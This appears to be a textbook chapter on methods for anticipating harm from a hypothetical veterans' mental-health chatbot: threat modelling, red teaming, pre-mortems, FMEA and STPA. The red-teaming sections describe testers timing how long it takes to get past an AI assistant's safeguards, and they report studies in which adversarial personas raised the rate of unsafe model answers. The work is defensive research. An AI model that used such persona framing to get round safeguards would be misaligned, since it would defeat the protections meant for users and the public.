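In the conference talk *Abusability Testing*, Ashkan Soltani (2019), a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that companies should examine how people might use their technology for harm. An article on MacSurfer reports his view that companies should take this as seriously as security.

A book excerpt on designing for safety, published in the web design magazine A List Apart, describes a process for anticipating deliberate misuse of a product. The team first reads about how people have abused similar products. It interviews advocates and survivors, offering to pay the survivors, but does not try to interview abusers. It then writes archetypes of an abuser and a survivor, spends at least four hours listing ways to misuse the product, and designs against them. Finally, people who do not know the product test it from the perspectives of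 both the abuser and the survivor.

In the abuser's test of a fitness app, for example, the tester plays a man who is trying to find out where his former girlfriend lives. She has made her profile private. If the tester can still learn anything about her location, the app enables stalking and the designers need to fix it. In the survivor's test of a smart thermostat, the tester tries to find out who keeps changing the temperature and how to remove that person's access.

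For the chatbot, the survivor's test would be whether a veteran can find out that someone else has opened her conversations and shut that person out without alerting him. Secrecy matters because, as Hutchings warns in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*, an abuser who discovers that his partner is seeking help may become violent.

### How security engineers build a threat model

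A threat model covers the assets that need protection, the actors who threaten them, the routes those actors could take, the safeguards in the way, and the risk that remains. Engineers usually begin by drawing a diagram of the system. Wuyts (2023) divides the work into four steps: modelling the system, finding the threats, mitigating them, and then reflecting and repeating. The diagram for the chatbot would show the path of a message from the phone to the VA's servers, to the company that runs the language model and back, and then the path of the summary into the counsellor's records. The engineers check the parts of the diagram against a list of threats.

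The best-known checklist is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised in 1999 and Microsoft adopted in 2002. Each of the six letters stands for a kind of threat. The definitions below follow *Threat Modeling*, a survey of twelve methods by Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018).

| Threat | Meaning | Possible case for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A fraudster copies the VA's app to collect veterans' details |
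| Tampering | Modifying data or software | Someone alters a summary before the counsellor reads it |
| Repudiation | Denying an action, honestly or not | An employee denies having opened a veteran's chats, and no log settles the matter |
| Information disclosure | Giving information to someone with no right to it | An outsider obtains stored conversations |
| Denial of service | Exhausting the resources a service needs | A flood of automated messages stops the chatbot from replying at night |
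| Elevation of privilege | Letting someone do what they have no permission to do | A receptionist's account opens clinical summaries |

STRIDE is a security method. MDN's *Privacy threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, explains that security threat modelling protects systems and data from attackers, while privacy threat modelling reduces risks to the people who use an application. For privacy, many engineers use LINDDUN, which researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed. It has seven categories:

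- Linking means connecting pieces of data about a person, even without a name. An advertiser might connect the app with other activity on the same phone.
- Identifying means working out who someone is. A chat with the name removed may still mention a unit, a date and a small town.
- Non-repudiation means that a person cannot deny something. A veteran might have to explain in a custody dispute what he typed on his worst night.
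- Detecting means learning that data exist without reading them. A relative who sees the app's icon knows that the veteran has asked for mental health support.
- Data disclosure means revealing personal data. The app might send whole conversations to a supplier that needs only error reports.
- Unawareness means that people do not know what happens to their data. A veteran may not realise that a counsellor will read a summary.
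- Non-compliance means breaking the law or the organisation's own rules, for example by keeping chats too long.

According to the Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, most companies think mainly of data disclosure and non-compliance. Other categories of privacy threat can do just as much damage. NIST gives an example in which a laboratory sends a person's sample to a technician known for work on one disease. Anyone who sees where the sample went can connect the sample with that disease, although nobody has disclosed a diagnosis.

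The two checklists conflict on one point. Engineers keep detailed logs because under STRIDE it is a threat if people can deny what they did, but under LINDDUN a record that prevents denial can itself be a threat. The VA needs some record to investigate a missed disclosure of suicidal intent, but the same record could hurt the veteran in court or at home. The VA could log which staff open a conversation and keep those logs for years, while deleting the conversation itself much sooner.

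Neither checklist is guaranteed to find every threat. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE. Shevchenko and colleagues summarise the result as a moderately low rate of false threats and a moderately high rate of missed ones. They add that with both checklists the number of threats can grow quickly as a system becomes more complex.

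The SEI ran a larger trial in which more than 250 people, from novices to professionals, worked in teams on a drone and an aircraft maintenance app. They used STRIDE, hostile personas or Security Cards, a deck of 42 prompts about attackers and the people they hurt. Teams with the cards found the most types of threat, but their results varied widely. Teams with personas were the most consistent and had the narrowest focus. Mead found that no method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. This suggests that the VA's team should write several personas, go through at least one checklist, and still expect to miss some threats.

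### When the asset is a person

Engineers who protect a computer can usually assume that the attacker and the authorised user are different people. Hutchings points out that in an abusive relationship the attacker often holds the account, pays the bill and administers the device. Such an attacker uses features exactly as their designers intended. A parent checking that a child has reached school looks technically the same as a man tracking his wife, so engineers cannot block the abuse without breaking the feature. Consent screens give little protection when the abuser is holding the phone.

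The routes an attacker can use change as well. *Children Are Not the Enemy* (2026), a paper on designing technology for children, treats any feature that lets someone contact a child, monitor them or make them visible to others as an attack surface. It gives parental dashboards as one example, and the summary that the chatbot sends to a counsellor is a similar feature. Hutchings and colleagues developed a checklist for such routes called HARMS, which stands for harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance.

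Engineers can catalogue many attacks on software once and reuse the catalogue, but threats to people depend on their circumstances. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) describes an approach in which researchers study a person's surroundings, the threats they perceive and how they protect themselves, then discuss with that person what works and what should change. The threats include emotional and relational harm. For example, a woman who shares a phone with her partner may delete her messages every evening. A product team that adds a feature to restore deleted chats would take away that protection.

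Technical safeguards also won't be enough. *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026), a study with young Chinese women who live alone, draws on earlier research tracing such risks to social norms, everyday technology and limits on where people can turn for help. So for the VA, one safeguard against Carl is a nurse who sees the veteran alone and asks whether she feels safe at home.

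### A threat model for the veterans' chatbot

One actor in the threat model below is a partner, though the ethical matrix gave partners a row as people the chatbot could harm. The assets are the veterans' safety, dignity and privacy, and the safety of people they know.

| Actor and aim | Asset at risk | Route | Safeguards | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An abusive partner wants to know what the veteran has disclosed | The veteran's safety | Reads the history on a shared phone | Short history, neutral notifications, the option of talking to the clinic by telephone instead | The partner demands to watch while the veteran uses the app |
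| The same partner wants the counsellor to distrust the veteran | The veteran's dignity and care | Writes to the chatbot in the veteran's name | The counsellor checks the summary with the veteran in private | The veteran is too frightened to correct it |
| A data buyer wants to know who has mental health problems | Privacy, and fair treatment by insurers and lenders | Buys data from a supplier whose software is in the app | No advertising or tracking software, and contracts that forbid resale | A supplier breaks the contract, and nobody notices |
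| A fraudster wants veterans' benefit payments | Money and trust in the VA | Imitates the app or its messages | Clinics hand out the download link, and the chatbot never asks for bank details | A veteran in distress believes the fraudster anyway |
| A veteran wants to frighten a former partner | The former partner's safety | Asks the chatbot for help | The chatbot refuses and suggests support | The veteran presents the request as something innocent |

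The data buyer may not break any law and would not think of himself as an attacker, so a team that looks only for criminals will probably leave him out. The VA built the chatbot in the last row to support veterans, but the person in danger has no account and no way to complain to the team.

The team must then decide which rows come first. If one veteran in 100 lives with a partner who monitors their phone, a service with 20,000 users has 200 such veterans. A sale of the whole database would affect all 20,000, though for most of them the consequences would be much less serious than violence. The partner also needs no skill or money. I would put the partner first and the supplier second, because the VA can deal with the supplier cheaply before signing a contract.

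### Using the threat model to plan red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully, which tests whether the threats identified in a threat model are real and whether the safeguards work. Without a threat model, testers tend to try whatever they are good at. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how threat modelling and red teaming can be used together. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, to cause large-scale harm.

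Threat-modelling experts first choose the most plausible path to harm and write a set of requests that a novice on that path would make. A paid red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them despite its safeguards, and the developer records how long each tester needs. An "uplift model" converts this time into an estimate of risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, the risk that the assistant adds.

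The safeguards work by slowing misuse. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant could complete a certain number of requests in six weeks, and evading the safeguards adds five weeks. The novice now needs eleven weeks to reach the same chance of success. If most people give up after eight, much of the risk added by the assistant disappears.

The developer launches the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold set beforehand, and keeps the red team working after launch. If the estimate is rising towards the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example figures, the safeguards failed completely and the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was enough.

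Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though developers can choose cautious versions. The argument also depends on the requests being representative, for which the evidence is expert judgement. If the experts overlooked a path to harm, the red team could spend months on the others and report reassuring results. Developers should therefore give testers some time to work without the list.

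The calculation would not suit the veterans' chatbot, because Carl needs only five minutes with the phone. Clymer and colleagues accept that such a case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. The VA's team can still take its agenda from the threat model, with a different test for each row:

- For the partner, a tester gets ten minutes with an unlocked phone and a fictional veteran's account, and the team records everything the tester learns.
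- For the veteran who wants to frighten someone, specialists in domestic abuse play the part, and the team counts how often the chatbot gives real help.
- For the data buyer, engineers record what the app sends to other companies, and lawyers read the contracts.

A red team that only typed messages to the chatbot would miss the first and third threats.

### Personas in automated red teaming

Human testers are expensive, and reading harmful material for weeks can distress them, so developers also use programs that rewrite test prompts automatically. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a program does better when it writes as a particular person. They added personas to RainbowPlus, a program that varies prompts by type of risk and style of attack. Some personas were experts with an adversarial aim, and others were ordinary users. The researchers wrote four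 themselves and had a language model generate others to suit each prompt. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, answered them and judged whether the answers were unsafe. Each of the nine conditions had 2,000 rewritten prompts.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six models from three families, again with GPT-4o as rewriter and judge. The table gives the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, and a variety score that is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

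| Persona | Success, 2025 | Success, 2026 (mean of six models) | Variety, 2025 | Variety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus alone) | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Political strategist (expert) | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
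| Generated experts | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Generated users | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The expert personas helped in both studies. The small advantage of the two fixed user personas in 2025 disappeared across six models. The remaining two conditions used generated personas without RainbowPlus's own instructions, and in 2025 the user version did worse than the baseline, at 0.08. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes attacks succeed, while details of everyday life make them more varied. If so, that is a good reason to begin a hostile persona with the motive, as the SEI does. But a language model judged which answers were unsafe, and an unsafe answer does not necessarily lead to harm.

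The 2026 study also included 11 practitioners, who wrote their own personas and edited the resulting prompts. Those who edited more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Because the sample was so small, Deng and colleagues treat these correlations as hypotheses. Everyone used the persona tool last, after practising with two other methods, so the study cannot show that the personas caused any improvement. Several participants held back less when they wrote as an invented character than when they wrote as themselves.

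One participant remarked that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the risk of stereotyping and recommend describing a persona's situation instead of what a group is supposedly like. They also recommend involving people with relevant experience when the stakes are high, and reporting the personas that failed to draw unsafe answers. For the VA, a persona of a night-shift worker who distrusts hospitals could help check whether the chatbot treats him as carefully as other veterans, but it would not replace testing with veterans who work nights.

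### Does attention to villains hide ordinary harm?

Critics can object that a team focused on bad actors will neglect the harm from ordinary use. None of the five rows in the chatbot's threat model mentions a veteran who comes to depend on the chatbot or a caller who waits too long for the crisis line. Bad actors are easier to imagine than slow changes in behaviour, and they are convenient for managers because the blame falls on someone else. Safeguards against them also have drawbacks for everyone. If the app deletes conversations after a week to thwart Carl, another veteran loses the notes he meant to show his counsellor.

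Defenders can reply that these methods do not require a malicious actor. Vallor's second question concerns foolish users, and van Deursen and Cannegieter add "confuse cases" for mistakes by confused users. Scenario Plus' *Misuse Cases* extends the format to dangerous failures that no hostile person causes. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of AI agents that control physical devices, includes both a malicious user and a well-meaning one who does not realise that an instruction is dangerous. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022) recommends that threat models cover harms the system itself could cause, and Microsoft wants teams to treat overreliance and persuasive wrong answers as seriously as security failures.

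This reply shows that teams can include ordinary harm, but not that they do. STRIDE has no category for overreliance, and a team that starts a persona from a motive will naturally imagine someone acting on purpose. The objection is therefore a good reason to use other methods alongside threat modelling, but not to drop it, because a team that assumed good faith would probably never have thought of Carl.

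The VA's team could also go back through its table and ask whether each harm could happen without anyone meaning harm. A teenage son might read the history by accident, and a well-meaning analyst at the VA might share data too widely. This step will not uncover harms that no particular person causes, such as growing dependence on the chatbot. To find those, the team has to start from the ways the system and the care around it could fail.

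## Starting from failure: edge-case review, pre-mortems and hazard analysis

The veterans' chatbot could do serious harm even if nobody misuses it. It might misread an unusual message, or it might work as designed while the clinic draws the wrong conclusion from its data. In an edge-case review, the team looks for unusual users, messages and circumstances that the chatbot handles badly. In a pre-mortem, the team assumes the project has already failed and explains why. Engineers also use two methods of hazard analysis. With Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), they examine how each part of a system, or each step of a process, could fail. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look for unsafe actions and missing feedback in the whole system, including its people and organisations.

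### Finding edge cases

Testers tend to start with the user they have in mind, perhaps a veteran in his forties who types plain English on a weekday afternoon. An edge case is a rare or extreme input, user or situation that the team did not mainly design the system for. To find edge cases methodically, the team lists the ways users, inputs and settings vary, then writes down an ordinary value and some extremes for each.

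| Dimension | Ordinary value | One extreme | Another extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the veteran | 45 | 19 | 88 |
| Language | Plain English | English mixed with Spanish | Dense military slang |
| Openness | Describes his feelings | Hides a plan in a joke | Insists that nothing is wrong |
| Length of the conversation | Ten minutes | One message | Five hours |
| Time | Weekday afternoon | 3 a.m. on a public holiday | An hour after the clinic cancels his appointment |
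| Surroundings | Alone, with a good signal | The signal drops during a reply | Someone else is reading the screen |

The chatbot may handle each extreme separately but fail when two coincide. For example, it might recognise a joke that hides a plan when the veteran writes in English, but miss the same joke in a mixture of English and Spanish.

Six dimensions with three values each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, which is more than most teams can check by hand. In pairwise testing, a common technique in software engineering, testers choose their cases so that every pair of values from different dimensions occurs together at least once. The table contains 135 such pairs. Each test conversation covers 15 of them, and about 15 well-chosen conversations are enough to cover them all.

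Pairwise testing can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide. The team should therefore add by hand the combinations with the worst possible outcomes, even if they seem rare. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 involves a veteran who hints at suicide in military slang at 3 a.m., when the clinic is closed. Over 200,000 conversations, this will happen about 100 times.

Before testing each case, the team should write down how the chatbot ought to respond, because almost any polite reply can look acceptable afterwards. The team should also run each case many times, since a language model can answer the same message differently. If the chatbot mishandles a message one time in ten, a single run will probably show nothing wrong, while 20 runs have an 88 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

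A review held once, just before launch, will miss cases that later changes create. Vallor recommends regular "risk sweeping" and illustrates it with a fictional health-device company. The company holds a meeting when someone proposes a product, at the prototype and beta-testing stages, and after release. Everyone must bring some risks, and managers note useful contributions in performance reviews. At every meeting, the team assumes it missed something at the last one. It also asks which risks are "remote but too serious to ignore", a description that fits many edge cases.

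### Testing each group separately

A system can perform well on average and still work badly for one group. Suppose clinicians write 1,000 test messages that disclose suicidal intent, and the team requires the chatbot to recognise at least 90 per cent of them.

| Who the message represents | Messages | Recognised | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans under 65 who write in English | 800 | 776 | 97% |
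| Veterans aged 65 or over who write in English | 150 | 141 | 94% |
| Veterans who mix English and Spanish | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 947 | 94.7% |

The chatbot passes comfortably overall, but it misses two in five disclosures from veterans who mix English and Spanish. These veterans send 5 per cent of the messages but account for 38 per cent of the missed disclosures.

A team that watches only the average could also make results worse for one group without noticing. If an update raised the rate for younger English writers to 99 per cent and lowered the rate for the mixed-language group to 40 per cent, the overall figure would rise to 95.3 per cent. The team should set a minimum for every group and hold back an update if any group falls below it.

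Small groups need more test messages than a proportional sample would include. With 50 messages, the true rate for the mixed-language group could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 72 per cent. With five messages, a chatbot that misses 40 per cent of disclosures would recognise all five about one time in 13, and the team might conclude that it works perfectly. To be 95 per cent confident that the chatbot misses fewer than one disclosure in 100, a team needs about 300 messages from that group with no misses.

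Testers also have to decide which groups to compare. Age, sex and ethnicity are obvious choices, but the way a person writes may affect a language model's replies more. Combinations matter too, because the chatbot could serve women and older veterans well overall but serve older women badly. But a team that compares 40 groups should expect about two of them to look unusually bad by chance. It can check those results on new messages before it changes anything.

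The same comparison should cover false alarms. If the chatbot treats former infantry soldiers' dark humour as a sign of danger, they may get so many needless referrals that they stop using the app. Lowering the threshold for everyone could improve recognition in the mixed-language group but cause more false alarms among the former soldiers.

### How to run a pre-mortem

The edge-case table contains only dimensions that somebody thought to include. Team members may also know of weaknesses that they do not like to mention, especially when a manager is enthusiastic about the launch. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the pre-mortem partly to make it easier to speak up. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a session that starts after the team has heard the plan:

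1. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, working alone and including things they would normally be too polite to raise.
3. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they continue until someone has recorded every reason.
4. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

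Participants in a pre-mortem imagine that the plan has already failed and describe what went wrong, instead of discussing what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary criticism session. A doubter therefore no longer has to argue that the plan is bad.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a man who had been silent in a long opening meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

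For the chatbot, the leader might announce that a year has passed, a veteran has died and the VA has withdrawn the app. A nurse could write that nobody read the chats at weekends. An engineer might write that the supplier replaced the language model in June and the team did not repeat its tests.

Vallor adapts the exercise to ethical failures, particularly those in which several small mistakes combine. The team asks what combination of causes would be most likely, what blind spots would lead to the failure, and "Why would we fail to act?" An invented video game company shows why the last question matters. After one of its games harmed players and offended the public, the company found that its staff had foreseen each problem at several points, but nobody had dealt with any of them because the creative, technical and marketing teams communicated poorly. The VA's team could fail in the same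 way if the nurses assumed the supplier was testing for slang and the supplier assumed nurses were reading the chats.

### The psychology behind the pre-mortem

Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for imagining that an event has already happened and then explaining it. In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people gave about 30 per cent more reasons when they did this, but the researchers did not assess how good those reasons were, as Collins points out in *The premortem*. Klein's description of the result, that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", is therefore misleading, though many accounts of the method repeat the figure.

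Collins describes one of the later experiments that tested the pre-mortem itself. Veinott and colleagues (2010), including Klein, asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. After the students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

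A smaller experiment by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), reported in *Premortem*, had a similar result. In it, 53 students considered a university's plan to get people to change their passwords after a security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, whether they worked alone or in groups made no significant difference to their confidence.

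Lower confidence in a plan is useful only if the plan deserves it, so the most relevant experiment for a product team is one that measured the quality of the risks people found. According to Collins, Gallop and colleagues (2016) divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan for fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a pre-mortem and the others brainstormed. Expert judges scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, suggested better changes to the plan, and were better at finding the unexpected problems that had occurred in the historical case behind the exercise.

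The torpedo experiment is encouraging, but it involved only one engineering project, and the participants knew the field. Engineers who have never worked with suicidal patients may not do as well with the chatbot, even if they vividly imagine its failure.

Pre-mortems may also lead people to blame failure on things outside their control. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in total, who predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem made people less overconfident, but they tended to blame their imagined failures on outside factors such as luck or the weather, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The participants worked alone on personal tasks, so a project team might behave differently. But the VA's team might still blame a careless supplier or veterans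 who ignored the instructions. The leader could ask everyone to include at least one cause of failure that the team could have prevented.

Evidence from real projects is more favourable but harder to interpret. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 pre-mortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site. It chose to review pre-mortems because the site credited them with greatly improving how project teams identified risks. Finding a risk does not prove that the project would have failed without the pre-mortem.

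### FMEA step by step

A pre-mortem produces whatever comes to mind, whereas FMEA takes the team through every part of the system. It began as a way of making equipment more reliable, and engineers have applied it to the space shuttle and to nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out seven steps when they asked 30 practitioners how FMEA and STPA might work for machine learning. For the chatbot, the steps might look like this:

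1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of the process. One function is to recognise messages that suggest suicidal intent.
2. Identify how each function could fail, which engineers call a failure mode. The chatbot might treat an indirect disclosure as small talk.
3. Describe the effect and score its severity. A veteran in danger gets no help, and could die.
4. Find the cause and score how often it will occur. The team may have tested too few messages in military slang.
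5. List the controls that could catch the failure, and score detection. A nurse might read chats that a second program has marked as doubtful.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the Risk Priority Number (RPN).
7. Decide what to do about each failure, using the RPN to set priorities.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Failure Mode, Effects Analysis* (2005) requires the team to consider failures that happen only under particular conditions of use, so the team can use its edge cases in the second step. The team must also give every action an owner and a target date. After acting, it scores the failure again, which makes it harder to close an item just because it was discussed.

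Each score runs from 1 to 10:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

A high RPN should mean a high priority, so the detection score has to be high when a failure is hard to detect. In the Indian standard, 10 means that there are no controls or that they cannot detect the failure, and 1 means that they will almost certainly detect it. The widely used handbook from the US and German car industry associations (AIAG and VDA, 2019) runs the scale in the same direction. Rismani and colleagues describe it the other way round, with 10 for the failures that controls are most likely to detect. A team that followed their wording would give a failure it almost always catches a higher priority than an otherwise identical one it never catches. The VA's team should follow the standard and the handbook, and print the meaning of 1 and 10 on the form.

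The Bureau's scoring tables are mainly for car makers, and it expects other industries to develop their own. The VA's team could keep the occurrence scale, which scores about 100 failures per million as a 2 and about 2,000 per million as a 5. For detection, the team could ask how likely someone is to catch the failure before it affects a veteran. Two failures of the chatbot might then score as follows.

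| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misses an indirect disclosure of suicidal intent | 10: a veteran could die | 2: rare | 5: the nurse's check catches some cases | 100 |
| The chatbot gives out-of-date opening hours for a clinic | 4: a wasted journey | 5: occasional | 5: a weekly check catches some errors | 100 |

The two failures have the same RPN, so a team that ranked its work by this number would give them equal priority.

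### Why the Risk Priority Number misleads

The calculation is correct in both cases (10 × 2 × 5 = 100 and 4 × 5 × 5 = 100), but multiplying the scores lets high frequency or difficulty of detection offset low severity. A failure with no discernible effect, which scores 1 for severity, would also reach 100 if it happened constantly and nobody could detect it (1 × 10 × 10). Twelve combinations of scores give an RPN of 100.

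The scores also rank categories rather than measure quantities, so a severity of 10 doesn't mean a failure is twice as bad as one scored 5. On the Bureau's occurrence scale, moving from 2 to 4 makes a failure ten times as frequent, from 100 to 1,000 per million, but only doubles the RPN. RPNs range from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different values can occur, and small differences between them mean very little.

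Engineers have long known about the problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards tells teams to give special attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 before turning to others. Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, explains that the older car industry method had a similar rule. It compares a failure that scores 10 × 8 × 3 with one that scores 3 × 8 × 10. Both come to 240, but the first can kill a customer, while the second is a minor annoyance.

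In their 2019 handbook, AIAG and VDA replaced the RPN with "action priority". The team looks up the combination of scores in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, introduced the same approach in its FMEA standard.

Some fields still use the RPN. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026), the team selected failures with an RPN of 100 or more for further evaluation, to keep the number manageable. With such a threshold, a failure that could kill a patient would escape further review if it scored 10 × 3 × 3 = 90. Two physicists scored each failure independently, and the team then settled differences by discussion. Nobody recorded how far apart the first scores were, so it is hard to judge whether a failure at 90 really differed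 from one at 100.

For the chatbot, the simplest solution is to sort failures by severity and use the other scores only to order failures of similar severity. The missed disclosure then goes to the top. The Bureau recommends reducing the severity score first, then occurrence, then detection, although it notes that only a design change can reduce severity. Extra checks by the nurse would improve only the detection score. Changing the design so that a person also calls every veteran weekly could make a missed message less dangerous.

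Sorting by severity does not help if the team thinks only of its customers. The Bureau defines severity by the effect on the customer, who can be the final user or the next stage of production. Other callers to the crisis line are neither, so the VA's team should score severity by the worst effect on any stakeholder in its ethical matrix.

FMEA also takes time that teams may not have. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026) describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight assessments. Participants had no time for seven of the others, and in three cases the person responsible thought the assessment unnecessary. The VA's team could start with the functions that could endanger someone's life and assess the rest later.

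### STPA: losses and hazards

Some accidents happen even though no part has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from car ferries in the US state of Washington. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the ferries sailed, the cars moved with them, and the devices disabled them all, as designed. Nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

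Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA to find problems of this kind. It treats safety as a matter of control. Every system contains controllers (people, programs or organisations), which take control actions that affect something else and receive feedback about the result. Accidents happen when control is inadequate, whether because a part broke or because working parts interacted badly.

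In the first step, the team decides which losses it wants to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. A loss can be anything that stakeholders find unacceptable. For the chatbot, the team might list three:

- L1: A veteran dies or suffers serious injury.
- L2: Someone else in a crisis dies or suffers serious injury.
- L3: A veteran goes without care that he needs.

The hazards are the states of the system that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas advise choosing hazards that the team can control, such as whether a disclosure reaches a nurse, and not outside conditions, such as whether a veteran's brother happens to visit that night. The team might write:

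- H1: A veteran has disclosed that he is in danger, and nobody who can help him knows [L1].
- H2: The crisis line has more calls than its staff can answer [L2].
- H3: A veteran's condition is getting worse, and his appointment is moving further away [L1, L3].

A common mistake is to write "the chatbot malfunctions", which describes a possible cause rather than a hazard. Leveson and Thomas recommend limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards, leaving out the word "unsafe" because it explains nothing, and linking each hazard to a loss. The team then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint. For example, H1 becomes a requirement that someone who can help learns of every disclosure in time.

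### STPA: drawing the control structure

In the second step, the team draws the controllers, placing those with more authority above those with less. Down arrows show control actions, and up arrows show feedback. The table below gives a simple version for the chatbot. Suppose the team has added a feature that asks each veteran to rate his distress from 0 to 10 at the end of a chat and shows the answer to his clinic.

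| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA leaders | Clinics | Set budgets and waiting-time targets | Average waits, number of app users |
| Scheduling clerk | The waiting list | Moves appointments forward or back | Distress scores, cancellations |
| Counsellor | The veteran's treatment | Plans care, asks for an urgent appointment | The chatbot's summary, then meetings with the veteran |
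| Chatbot | The conversation | Replies, urges the veteran to ring the crisis line | The veteran's messages |

Leveson and Thomas stress that control does not imply obedience. The veteran can ignore the advice to ring the crisis line, just as a pilot in an emergency can disregard an instruction from air traffic control.

This small table already shows some gaps. The chatbot cannot detect whether a veteran rang the crisis line or whether anyone answered. VA leaders receive figures on how many people use the app, but not on whether those people are getting better. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the structure can make such flaws "painfully obvious" before anyone has analysed any failures.

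The team can start the analysis with just one controller, one control action and something to control, then add detail as the design develops. Starting early also makes it easier to act on the results.

### STPA: finding unsafe control actions

In the third step, analysts take each control action in turn and ask when it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities, illustrated below with the chatbot's advice to ring the crisis line.

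| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The chatbot does not urge a veteran to ring when he has hinted at a plan to kill himself [H1] |
| The controller takes it | The chatbot urges a veteran to ring when he is sad but in no danger, and the line has no spare staff [H2] |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The chatbot asks 20 minutes of questions before it urges a veteran to ring, and he puts the phone down first [H1] |
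| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The chatbot changes the subject when the veteran does, although he is still in danger [H1] |

Every entry needs a context, because the same advice can save one veteran and waste another's time. The context should describe what is true, not what the controller believes. In the fourth step, the team looks for the reasons behind mistaken beliefs.

An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard exists, because analysts using STPA consider the worst case. A nurse who reads the doubtful chats might catch a disclosure that the chatbot missed, but the nurse could be ill, or the second program might not mark the chat as doubtful. The VA's team would want the chatbot to respond properly whether or not a nurse was watching.

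Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe action falls into one of them. A team can still miss cases if nobody knows, for example, that veterans hint at suicide in slang or that a crisis line is short of staff on Saturday nights. The table gives specialists and former patients something specific to correct.

### STPA: a harm in which nothing fails

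In the fourth step, the team writes loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe control action could come about. The scenarios also cover how a safe action could fail to have the right effect, for instance if a veteran tries to ring the crisis line but his phone has no signal.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes how the Mars Polar Lander was lost. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and vibrated, and their sensors gave a signal that normally meant it had touched down. The software treated this as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers expected the false signals, but nobody had written them into the software's requirements.

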